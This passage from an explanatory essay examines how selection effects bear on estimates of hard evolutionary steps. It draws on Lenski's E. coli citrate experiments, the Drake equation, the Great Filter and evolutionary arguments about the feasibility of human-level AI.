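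They think language meets the same conditions. Words only work if speakers and listeners share conventions, and people pass on those conventions by using language. The waggle dance of honeybees does not meet the conditions, because a bee can tell others where to find distant food but can't embed one message in another, say that something is not the case, or leave a record that later bees could revise.

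The conjecture is about how rarely evolution gets through such a bottleneck. Prokopenko and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a standard game called the stag hunt. Suppose hunting a hare always yields 3 units of food, hunting a stag with a willing partner yields 4, and hunting a stag alone yields nothing. If a fraction x of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter who meets partners at random gets 4x on average. Hunting stags therefore yields more than hunting hares only if x is above 3/4. Below that, stag hunting dies out, even though everyone would get more food if they all did it. A new signal has the same problem if too few others understand it.

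Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that when problems of signalling and cooperation are linked, the system may have saddle points. Near a saddle point, the system behaves like a ball rolling down a mountain ridge towards a pass, which a slight push to either side would send into a valley. If the transitions to the genetic code and language have this structure, only a narrow set of evolutionary paths will lead through them.

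Prokopenko and colleagues don't simulate the evolution of either code or estimate a probability. They warn against generalising from the only history of life we know, since these bottlenecks may be less restrictive elsewhere. The mutual dependence between code and interpreter is a good reason to take a low chance seriously. But the two could have improved together from crude beginnings, and the researchers accept that a long period of gradual change probably came first. They also say that cooperation is easier to sustain in local clusters.

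Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the genetic code had to appear early or not at all, because chemistry based on RNA could otherwise have settled into a stable state without proteins. The same is true of any hard step that must happen before evolution reaches a dead end. If they are right, the code's early appearance is no evidence that it was easy to produce. Its single origin is also no evidence that it was hard to produce, if the first code eliminated its rivals.

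### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, is much better evidence about how hard a trait is to evolve than a single origin is. Observers need only their own lineage to succeed, so the selection effect does not apply to origins in other lineages, just as it would not apply to a second origin of life.

The last column of the earlier table shows how informative a second origin is. If μ is 0.001, only about one in 2,000 of the planets where the innovation arose will have a second origin, compared with 42% if μ is 1. Finding a second origin therefore favours μ = 1 over μ = 0.001 by a factor of more than 800.

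For intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom cite octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and can use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago. Humans could have evolved without any of these animals becoming clever, so getting from that worm-like ancestor to an octopus probably wasn't extraordinarily hard.

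The octopus lineage differs somewhat from the run that the chemist picked in advance, because people noticed octopuses for being clever. But biologists can also see related lineages that evolved differently, such as clams, which are molluscs like octopuses but have no central brain. We can't make this comparison for planets as long as Earth is the only one known to have life.

All these animals share any luck that their common ancestor had. If nerve cells were extremely improbable, for example, the lineage leading to humans needed luck to get them, and octopuses inherited the benefit of that same luck. Convergence is therefore evidence only about what happened after the lineages split. More distant relatives generally provide stronger evidence because they share less inherited luck. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (2026) notes that convergence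 also becomes less likely as species become more distantly related. For both reasons, octopuses are more informative than elephants.

*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes a study in which self-copying computer programs with no prior history evolved towards many different end states. As the programs accumulated history, their range of likely outcomes narrowed. Lineages may therefore repeat an outcome because their shared ancestor left them few alternatives, even if most other ancestors would never have led to it.

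Lineages on one planet also share an environment. Blount describes sticklebacks, small fish that colonised Canadian lakes from the sea within the last 12,000 years. In several lakes, they independently split into two forms, one living near the bottom and the other in open water. These splits all happened in lakes that the sea had flooded a second time, bringing in a new wave of fish. Other lakes with similar conditions have only one form, so the repeated splits don't show that the outcome is easy without a second flooding. Similarly, octopuses and crows both evolved on a planet with plenty of oxygen and a long period of stable habitability, so their intelligence is not evidence that other planets often have these conditions.

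The repeated evolution of intelligence like that of an octopus or a crow also doesn't show how hard it was to go further. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals, and take this as a reason to doubt that human intelligence was a hard step. But if the last stretch were the hard one, we would also expect to see many clever species and only one with a technological civilisation. Prokopenko and colleagues interpret the structured calls of birds and whales this way, as the signals of species that approached language without reaching it. The last stretch also matters to anyone using evolution to judge how hard AI is to build, and we know of only one species that completed it.

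### Rerunning evolution in a flask

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1989 that we imagine rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. *Replaying evolution* (Blount, 2017) explains that Gould thought the outcome would depend heavily on small details of history. Nobody can rerun evolution on a whole planet, but microbiologists can rerun it in bacteria and count the runs that fail.

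In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold. It also freezes revivable samples every 500 generations. The bacteria live on glucose, but the medium contains about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. Any cell that could do so would have a large supply of food to itself.

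Many changes happened in all twelve populations. They all became better at growing in these conditions and lost the ability to use the sugar ribose, through similar deletions of DNA. But only one population evolved the ability to live on citrate in the presence of oxygen. A weak form of this ability appeared after about 31,000 generations and a stronger one by 33,000.

The laboratory first replayed the population's evolution by accident. When the flask turned unusually cloudy in January 2003, the researchers suspected contamination and discarded the population. They restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and within three weeks it was cloudy again. Tests then showed that the cloudiness came from Lenski's own bacteria growing on citrate.

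The bacteria may have taken so long to evolve citrate use because it required a single, extremely rare mutation, or because it depended on earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by restarting evolution from samples of the population taken at different times. Citrate use should be equally likely to evolve from a sample of any age if the first explanation is right, and should evolve more often from later samples if the second is.

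According to Blount's thesis, no citrate users appeared among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 × 10^12 cells grown from 60 samples taken from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, three separate sets of replays all showed this pattern. Blount and colleagues concluded that one or more earlier mutations had raised the chance of evolving citrate use from immeasurably low to very low, but high enough for it to happen.

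The failures put an upper limit on p. If N trials all fail, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a larger p would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For the ancestral strain, this limit is about one in 3 trillion per cell.

Later research explains part of what changed. The immediate cause of citrate use was a DNA duplication that placed the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) reports that the bacteria had earlier adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of other cells. This appears to have altered their metabolism so that access to citrate, previously harmful, became slightly helpful. Competition had also eased because mutations with large benefits became rarer as the bacteria adapted, so a weak citrate user was less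 likely to lose out to a rival with a more beneficial new mutation.

### The same trait in a few weeks

In 2016 another group obtained citrate users far more quickly, as two of its members describe in a later letter, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025). When the group gave *E. coli* citrate as its only carbon source, several independent citrate users evolved within 12 to 100 generations. The group also repeated Lenski's procedure but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, which gave cells more time to live on citrate after the glucose ran out. Citrate users then appeared after one or two transfers.

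| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Ancestral cells of Lenski's strain | None in 8.4 × 10^12 cells |
| Samples from the first 15,000 generations | None in 9 × 10^12 cells |
| Samples from later generations | Some citrate users |
| Twelve populations with daily transfers | One population, after about 31,000 generations |
| Strain K12 with citrate as the only carbon source | Several origins within 12 to 100 generations |
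| Strain K12 with weekly transfers | Several origins within one or two weeks |

Minnich and Hovde conclude that citrate use never depended on a rare history. They attribute much of the delay to Lenski's choice of strain. The citrate transporter brings in citrate, which has six carbon atoms, in exchange for a molecule with four, such as succinate. Strain K12 can take the succinate back up, but a broken gene prevents Lenski's strain from doing so without a further mutation. If Lenski had started with K12, they say, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly.

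That is a reasonable prediction, but the fast experiments with K12 changed the food or timing as well as the strain, so they don't show what K12 would do with daily transfers. Minnich and Hovde report that Lenski and others consider the fast experiments irrelevant to how citrate use arose in the original populations, and they cite *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) for this objection. Leon and colleagues note that after 30 years, citrate use had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

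Minnich and Hovde also calculate that the two mutations Lenski's strain needed have a combined chance of about 10^−14 per cell. They compare this with roughly 10^14 cells produced over 33,000 generations and infer that no special history was necessary. The match is less close with Blount's initial population size of about 5 × 10^8 cells a day, which over some 5,000 days gives 2.5 × 10^12 cells for one population, or 3 × 10^13 for all twelve.

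Multiplying the two chances also assumes that the mutations had to occur together. Weak citrate users existed before strong ones, so the second mutation could have occurred among the weak users' descendants. If the chance per cell had been the same throughout, later samples should not have produced citrate users more often than earlier ones in the replays.

The two sets of experiments are compatible if they measured the chance of the same trait evolving in different kinds of trial. In the replays, a cell of Lenski's ancestral strain had less than about a one in 3 trillion chance of producing a citrate user, but a flask of K12 with only citrate to eat could produce several within weeks. Anyone who asks how improbable eukaryotic cells were also has to specify the trial: which microbes were present, how much oxygen they had, what they were competing with and how long they had.

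## Estimates that multiply the chances of successive stages

A technological species needs a suitable planet, life on that planet, and then a long series of further transitions. The chance of passing every stage is the product of the chances of passing each one, as long as each chance takes the earlier successes as given. The best-known estimate of this kind is the equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting on searching for other civilisations:

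N_c = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N_c is the average number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy at any one time (N is the number of trials). The first six factors give the number that appear each year, and L is how many years each one lasts. Multiplying the two gives the average number present, just as a shop has five customers in it on average if ten enter each hour and each stays for half an hour. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses the ranges in the last column.

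| Factor | Meaning | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | New stars per year | Measured | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | Measured | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | Partly measured | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of those planets where life arises | Earth only | Practically 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | Earth only | 0.001 to 1 |
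| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | Earth only | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | Earth only, so far | 100 to 10 billion |

Astronomers have evidence from other stars for only the first three factors. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) puts R* at about two solar masses of new stars a year, and several methods suggest that f_p is close to 1. The value of n_e depends heavily on what counts as habitable. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, assume that 20% of stars have a habitable planet, or 20 billion in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, impose many more conditions and work with 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets. Anyone who uses the larger count should assume a lower f_l, because many of those planets may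 lack something that life needs.

### Why best guesses mislead

Most people who use the equation put in a single number for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues found published values of N_c from 0.0003 to 100 million, with 64% of them above 100. Values that high make it puzzling that we see nobody. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

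A simple example shows how best guesses can create the puzzle. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally likely. The best guess for each factor is then 0.1, and their product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. If the chance per star really were one in a billion, the probability of an empty galaxy would be e^−100, or 3.7 × 10^−44.

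When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The expected number of civilisations still averages 100, but a minority of draws with very high numbers pull that average up. The median draw gives an expected number of about 9, and about a quarter of draws give less than one. A factor can be at most twice its best guess but can easily be ten times smaller, and the chance that at least one of the nine is below 0.02 is 61%.

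Using best guesses fails because it treats the 100 billion stars as independent trials with a known chance of success. If that chance were one in a billion, some trials would almost certainly succeed. But if the true chance is much lower, it is lower at every star, so having more stars doesn't average out the error.

### How likely is it that we are alone?

In their main model, Sandberg and colleagues give abiogenesis by far the widest range. They write the expected number of origins per planet as λVt, where V is the volume of suitable chemistry, t the time available and λ the rate per unit of volume and time. The fraction of planets with life is then

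f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

They consider t uncertain by about three orders of magnitude. They allow at least 20 orders of magnitude for V, since the reactions might need a thin film with unusual concentrations instead of a whole ocean. The rate λ is more uncertain still, because the time a random search takes grows exponentially with the size of the molecule being sought. They represent this uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

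The mean of N_c in this model is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. There is a 52% chance that N_c is below 1, which the paper treats as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The chance that it is below 10^−10, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe, is 38%. A check that randomly recombined other researchers' published guesses for each factor gave 30% and 10% for the same two probabilities.

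The higher figures depend mainly on the width of one bell curve. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, the model gives a 41% chance that N_c is below 1. Raising the centre of the curve by ten orders of magnitude changes little. But if the standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would fall from 38% to about 1%. The odds researchers have calculated from chemistry vary enormously with the route they assume, which is a good reason to use a wide curve but doesn't establish how wide it should be. The model therefore gives us strong reason not to be surprised by an empty galaxy, but much less reason to trust its exact percentages.

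### What the empty sky adds

Sandberg and colleagues then update these probabilities to account for the absence of any sign of other civilisations. The effect depends on how one interprets that absence.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median f_l | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
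| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^−6 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^−19 | 900,000 |
| No settlement has reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^−38 | 1 million |

Searches for signals have little effect on these estimates because they cover so few stars. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) estimates that about 200,000 single, old, Sun-like stars lie within 650 light years, out of 20 billion in the galaxy. Even if none of the 200,000 has a transmitting civilisation, the 95% rule applied earlier to the failures in Lenski's bacteria still allows a share as high as 3 in 200,000, which would mean 300,000 such civilisations across the galaxy.

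The lack of settlement is much stronger evidence, because most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around 10 million years, a tiny fraction of its age. But this assumes that some civilisations would spread and that we would notice. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that settlement is impossible or invisible should put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at about two in three, instead of 99.6%.

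### Water, Neptunes and humans

None of these calculations uses Earth as a sample to estimate f_l or f_i. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, explain why with two examples. Someone who had never seen another planet might assume that Earth is typical and infer that most planets have liquid water on their surfaces. That conclusion would be wrong, and the inference fails because we could hardly have evolved on a planet without water. The same reasoning does work when used to infer that planets like Neptune are common, because they have had no obvious influence on our existence. Astronomers have found that such planets are very common.

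Like the Neptunes, the silence of the sky is mostly something we weren't bound to observe, since a species could evolve in a galaxy full of other civilisations' radio signals. Settlement is a partial exception. If anyone had settled Earth long ago, humans would probably not have evolved, so we were bound to find Earth unsettled. But neighbouring stars and distant galaxies also look untouched, and we could have evolved even if they didn't.

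Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, think that humanity should also count as evidence. They accept Whitmire's argument for using the probability of life on Earth as it stood before life arose. They discard all values below 0.051 for the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe, because the chance of at least one would then be below 5%. In their reconstruction of the model by Sandberg and colleagues, this lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, but the chance that we are alone in the galaxy only from 48% to 32%.

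Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed. Even if it is true, their result depends on requiring a civilisation somewhere in the observable universe. Kipping and Lewis reject such a requirement because the whole universe appears to be much larger. Including more planets lowers the limit, just as it lowers the floor of 1/N under Full Indexical Conditioning.

### The Great Filter

Hanson treats the silence as a constraint on the whole path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space. He lists nine steps, and says the list is incomplete:

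1. the right kind of star system
2. reproducing molecules, such as RNA
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. our present stage
9. expansion through space.

If none of the 10^22 or so stars around us has produced such an expansion, the chance per star can't be much higher than one in 10^22. In terms of the chances of the nine steps,

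p_1 × p_2 × … × p_9 ≲ 10^−22

Hanson's name for whatever makes this product so small is the Great Filter.

We can't tell from the constraint which step is hard. One step with a chance of 10^−22 would satisfy it if all the others were certain, and so would many moderately difficult steps. But some popular explanations are insufficient on their own. If only one civilisation in a million avoided destroying itself, that would account for 6 of the 22 orders of magnitude. If life arose only once per galaxy, about 11 of the 22 would still need explaining.

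Hanson concluded that evidence of easy early steps would be bad news, because more of the filter would then lie ahead of us. He thinks most of the filter is probably in the biological steps, and Sandberg and colleagues also place it in the past. In their model, the failure to detect other civilizations lowers the median f_l (the fraction of suitable planets where life arises) by as much as 37 orders of magnitude, but at most halves the median L (how long civilizations remain detectable). The effect on f_l is larger because f_l has the widest range, so it could most easily be tiny. They say the conclusion could change if the past factors were uncertain by less than seven orders of magnitude, or if f_c (the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable) were radically uncertain.

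Rahvar and Rouhani reach a different conclusion from the same silence because they start by assuming that the past steps were easy. They set the chance that a habitable planet produces technological life to 1. With a million such planets, each habitable for 5 billion years, the average number of civilisations at any time is

10^6 × L / (5 × 10^9)

This stays at or below one only if civilisations last no more than 5,000 years on average. If only one habitable planet in a thousand produced technological life, the limit would rise to 5 million years. Rahvar and Rouhani present 5,000 years as an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, which they defend by pointing out that life began quickly on Earth and that evolution tends to increase complexity. Both arguments rely largely on the history of Earth, the one planet where we could not have found that technological life failed to develop.

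### How multiplied estimates go wrong

Multiplying the chances of successive stages can give the wrong answer if each chance isn't conditional on the earlier stages. Suppose half of all planets are good, with a 20% chance of developing life and then a 20% chance that the life becomes intelligent. The other half have no chance of either. Averaged over all planets, each chance is 10%, and multiplying them gives 1%. The right answer is 2%, because only good planets develop life, so the second chance should be 20%.

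Our uncertainties about different stages can also be correlated. Sandberg and colleagues treat their factors as uncorrelated. They tested two possible sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects. Stronger correlations can make both very high and very low numbers of civilisations more likely. If all nine factors in the toy case had the same unknown value, the average number of civilisations would rise from 100 to 5,120, but the chance of an empty galaxy would also rise, from 21% to 28%.

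An estimate will be too low if it leaves out other routes to the same result, because the total chance is the sum over all routes. Drake's equation follows one path, which resembles Earth's. Kipping and Lewis mention another possible home for life, moons that tides keep warm around planets with no star. Hanson points out that, for the Great Filter, extra routes imply that each route is harder. If there are ten equally good routes and the sky is still empty, each must be about ten times harder than a single route would have to be.

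Adding stages can make almost anything look improbable. People who don't know how likely a stage is tend to give it a middling probability, such as 50%. Ten such stages give a total of about one in a thousand, and twenty give about one in a million. But describing a process in finer detail doesn't make it less likely. If the total chance is 50% and the process is split into ten equally likely stages, each must have a chance of about 93%. Baak and Snoek note that the Rare Earth hypothesis, which holds that planets like ours are rare, adds five fractions to the equation. Those fractions are legitimate only if they describe further requirements and the later factors take them into account. Forecasts of AI that multiply many conditions have the same weakness, as does the toy case, where a tenth factor would cut the average from 100 civilisations to 10.

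Very small factors are another danger, because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose a biologist calculates that a stage has a one-in-a-million chance, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the calculation is mistaken and the true figure is 50%. Averaging over both possibilities gives about 5%, which is 50,000 times the calculated chance. The estimate then depends much more on how likely the calculation is to be wrong than on its result.

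People usually defend the equation by saying that nobody has to use it as a calculator. The astronomer Jill Tarter called it "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance", and *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* likewise values it for reminding people which terms they don't know. This seems right to me, because without separate factors it would be hard to see that Rahvar and Rouhani conclude that civilisations are short-lived by assuming that life and intelligence arise easily. But it is a better reason to write down the factors, preferably with ranges, than to multiply them into a single number.

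### Merging the stages

Kipping and Lewis avoid having to choose stages by combining them all into one rate. They compare how often civilisations appear on an empty site, such as a star system, with how often existing ones end. If r is the ratio of the first rate to the second, the share of sites with a civilisation settles at

F = r / (1 + r)

They give equal weight to every factor of ten in r, which puts most of the probability on a cosmos that is either almost empty or almost full. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had made a similar argument about trying to dissolve an unknown chemical in many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or hardly any, because a roughly even split would require the conditions in the room to be right at the threshold for dissolving.

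The sky doesn't look full, so Kipping and Lewis argue that anyone who expects the search to succeed must believe in a narrow range between empty and full, which they call a fine-tuning problem. Modern surveys cover 1,000 to 10,000 targets, so F would have to be at least one in 10,000 for a survey to expect a success, and probably much higher. How improbable that is depends on how low r might be. If the prior runs up to r = 1, the range above 10^−4 has 40% of the probability when the lower limit is 10^−10, 13% when it is 10^−30 and 4% when it is 10^−100.

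Kipping and Lewis see no sensible lower limit for r. To show how small it could be, they cite an estimate of one in 10^77 for forming proteins by chance. Like Hoyle's odds, that estimate assumes a particular route. Their pessimism therefore comes from a prior with a very long tail, not from evidence that any past transition was hard.

They also argue against a nearly full cosmos on the grounds that Earth had no civilisation for most of its history. This is weak evidence, because in their model a civilisation can only appear on an unoccupied site, so any species that evolved on its own planet would find that it had been empty before. The appearance of the rest of the sky is better evidence. They don't extend their pessimism to simple life, since a cosmos full of microbes would look much like ours. Kipping later added that the argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to technology that spreads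 by itself, because a universe full of it would have no observers.

### Taking the waiting times from Earth

Spahn and Teufl published their recalculation in November 2026. In their model, a habitable planet can move forward or back between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "space age" in which it can send and receive signals. They calculate the probability that a signal would have reached Earth during the 65 years or so in which we could have noticed one.

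One example uses three average durations from Earth's history: 500 million years without life, 4 billion with primitive life and 1 million with intelligent life. It assumes that a space age lasts 1,000 years and that we could detect signals from up to 500 light years away, a range containing about 2 million stars. The probability of contact is then 23%. Another calculation varies the durations and extinction risks at random. If 60% of stars have a habitable planet, the median probability of contact is below 42%, or below 6% if planets typically take about as long as Earth did to reach a space age.

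Spahn and Teufl accept that we can infer little from the success of life on Earth about how probable the move from primitive to intelligent life was. But the durations they use also come from Earth, where even a very hard step had to finish in time. In their random trials, the average time for each of the first two stages is never more than 10 billion years, so the trials exclude very hard steps from the outset.

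This affects some of their conclusions more than others. If primitive life typically took 4 trillion years to become intelligent instead of 4 billion, contact would be roughly a thousand times less likely, and the silence would be even less surprising. But their example also implies that about 99% of habitable planets around Sun-like stars have life by the middle of the star's lifetime. That prediction depends on life typically taking 500 million years to begin, a figure they take from Earth. If it typically took a trillion years, only about 1% of such planets would ever have life.

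## What human evolution says about the difficulty of building AI

Some researchers also use Earth's history to estimate how hard it will be to build human-level AI, meaning AI that at least matches people in nearly all kinds of thinking. They reason that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan ahead, probably can too.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this evolutionary argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). Intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and molluscs, which suggested to Moravec that it was easier to build than people often assumed. One of his examples came from a Cousteau film in which an octopus tries to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl, retreats to its den several times, and finally pulls out the cork.

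Moravec thought people could match evolution's results "in short order", and compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, but people then far surpassed them within a few decades. Early aircraft builders struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, and he thought AI researchers similarly lacked computing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) disputed this, on the grounds that the AI ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power.

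The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably produce AI within centuries. Chalmers accepted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck. He therefore reworded it to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and still found the argument plausible.

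The rewording doesn't remove the problem, because a process can be entirely mechanical and still succeed on only one planet in 10^1000. If "nonmiraculously" also excludes luck on that scale, the existence of humans isn't enough to establish the premise. Brains prove that intelligence is physically possible, as birds did for flight, but not that a working design is easy to find.

### Where luck enters the argument

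Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument in more detail:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce human-level AI.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

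They regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The selection effect undermines the second. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who exists to make the argument will wrongly conclude that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, but any planet where they evolved would have intelligence. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman describes a naive engineer who overlooks this difference and reasons that sonar and intelligence are probably about equally hard to produce because both evolved on Earth.

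*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) points out that nature may have been lucky and evolved intelligence much faster than usual, or unlucky and taken longer. These possibilities don't simply cancel out, because nobody exists to make the estimate on planets where evolution was too unlucky to produce intelligence in time.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a version of the argument in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. This version requires enough computing power to repeat evolution's search, and it assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, engineers might have to simulate about a million planets to produce it.

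### The verdict under each rule

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, almost regardless of other evidence. SIA also favours the feasibility of AI by making it likely that we are simulated, since advanced AI would make large populations easier to simulate.

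However, SIA may count against the most powerful kinds of AI. It tends to favor the explanation that we see no alien civilizations because of barriers that come after intelligence evolves, such as the difficulty of interstellar travel. Katja Grace argues that AI might be better than people at overcoming such barriers, so the absence of visible civilizations should make us doubt that anyone builds AI capable of doing so. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the argument's strength depends on how plausible other explanations are, and that the possibility that we live in a simulation arguably makes it irrelevant.

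Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence isn't evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. But octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately, which is evidence against a very hard step between the first nervous systems and animals like these. Earth will also stay habitable for about another billion years, and this makes a large number of hard steps less likely. If there were 100, only about one in 5 billion planets where intelligence evolved would still have a fifth of its habitable window left, as Earth does.

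Ruling out some ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve lowers the probability that it was hard, though perhaps not by much. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that it was not hard and divides the other 50% equally among three places for a single very hard step: before the first nervous systems, between those and animals like crows, and between such animals and humans. If evidence from convergent evolution rules out the middle possibility, the probability that intelligence was hard to evolve falls from 50% to 40%. The probability of a very hard step after the first nervous systems, which probably matters more for AI, falls from 33% to 20%.

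Shulman and Bostrom describe the result under SSA as mixed, with "perhaps moderate support" for the premise. They accept that the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, since even two or three hard steps could make success as rare as one in 10^1000.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. They applied this conclusion only to the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The review also describes convergent evolution as unbiased evidence, but Shulman and Bostrom attach several caveats to it. Animals that evolved intelligence separately may share some of our luck, and their brains may work in ways that don't scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can beat people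 at chess but can't adapt to other kinds of thinking. Moravec noted that some of birds' learning abilities depend on brain regions that mammals lack. This makes it more likely that those abilities evolved independently, but less clear that they are a step towards a brain like ours.

Shulman's slides list three explanations that remain after accounting for the clever animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may have been a hard step between such animals and humans. Or our common ancestor with them may have had, by luck, a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* argues that nature has little room for human-like intelligence, whether or not it is likely to evolve, so the lack of a second human-level species doesn't show which explanation is right.

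Conditioning on all the evidence does not avoid the choice between SSA and SIA, because we must still choose exactly what to condition on. For each theory of evolution, we would ask how probable it is that a planet with human-level intelligence also has clever octopuses and a billion years left. This helps to identify which facts matter, but the answer also depends on how we assume we came to be considering this planet. Treating Earth as a random draw from all planets with civilisations gives the same answer as SSA with that reference class. Conditioning on the existence of someone with exactly our memories, as Neal proposes, usually gives the same answer as SIA.

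### The last six million years

A hard step between apes and humans would matter especially for AI, because engineers could reproduce everything a chimpanzee can do and still have the hardest part ahead of them. Many writers have assumed there was one. As Prokopenko and colleagues note, Carter's two original examples of hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Every list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* includes the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

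Shulman and Bostrom use a date of 6 million years ago for the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. In the hard-steps model, the waits for n hard steps and the time left at the end divide the window T at random. The probability that a given wait lasts no longer than t is therefore

1 − (1 − t/T)^n

With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, this probability is about 0.5% for a wait of 6 million years. *Chapter 14 Human Evolution*, from an online textbook, puts the common ancestor between 6.5 and 9.3 million years ago. Using the older date raises the probability to only 0.8%.

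Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step occurred in this interval. If there had been two, the second would have come less than 6 million years after the first. In the model, only about one successful planet in 200 would have so short a wait between its last two hard steps.

A hard step could have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, even though the interval seems too short for one. If 6 million years were a typical wait, there would have to be about 900 hard steps, and Earth would probably have only about 6 million years left. But the wait for a step starts when its prerequisites are in place, which could have been long before the separation. Similarly, someone might try combinations on a lock for half an hour and find the right one in the last minute, so the last minute alone doesn't show how long the lock takes to open.

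If civilisation follows quickly once the last hard step is complete, we should also expect that step to be recent. We need to know how long the step had been possible before it happened. For each date when it might first have become possible, the table gives the probability of a wait at least that short, again assuming five hard steps in 5.5 billion years.

| When the last prerequisite was in place | Chance of so short a wait |
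|---|---|
| 6 million years ago (common ancestor with chimpanzees) | 0.5% |
| 70 million years ago (roughly when primates appeared) | 6% |
| 100 million years ago (common ancestor with elephants) | 9% |
| 300 million years ago (common ancestor with crows) | 24% |
| 600 million years ago (large multicellular animals) | 44% |

Carter takes the last hard step to be the development of a large brain and the one before it to be the appearance of large animals, which corresponds to the bottom row. On that view, a hard step in the past 6 million years would not be surprising.

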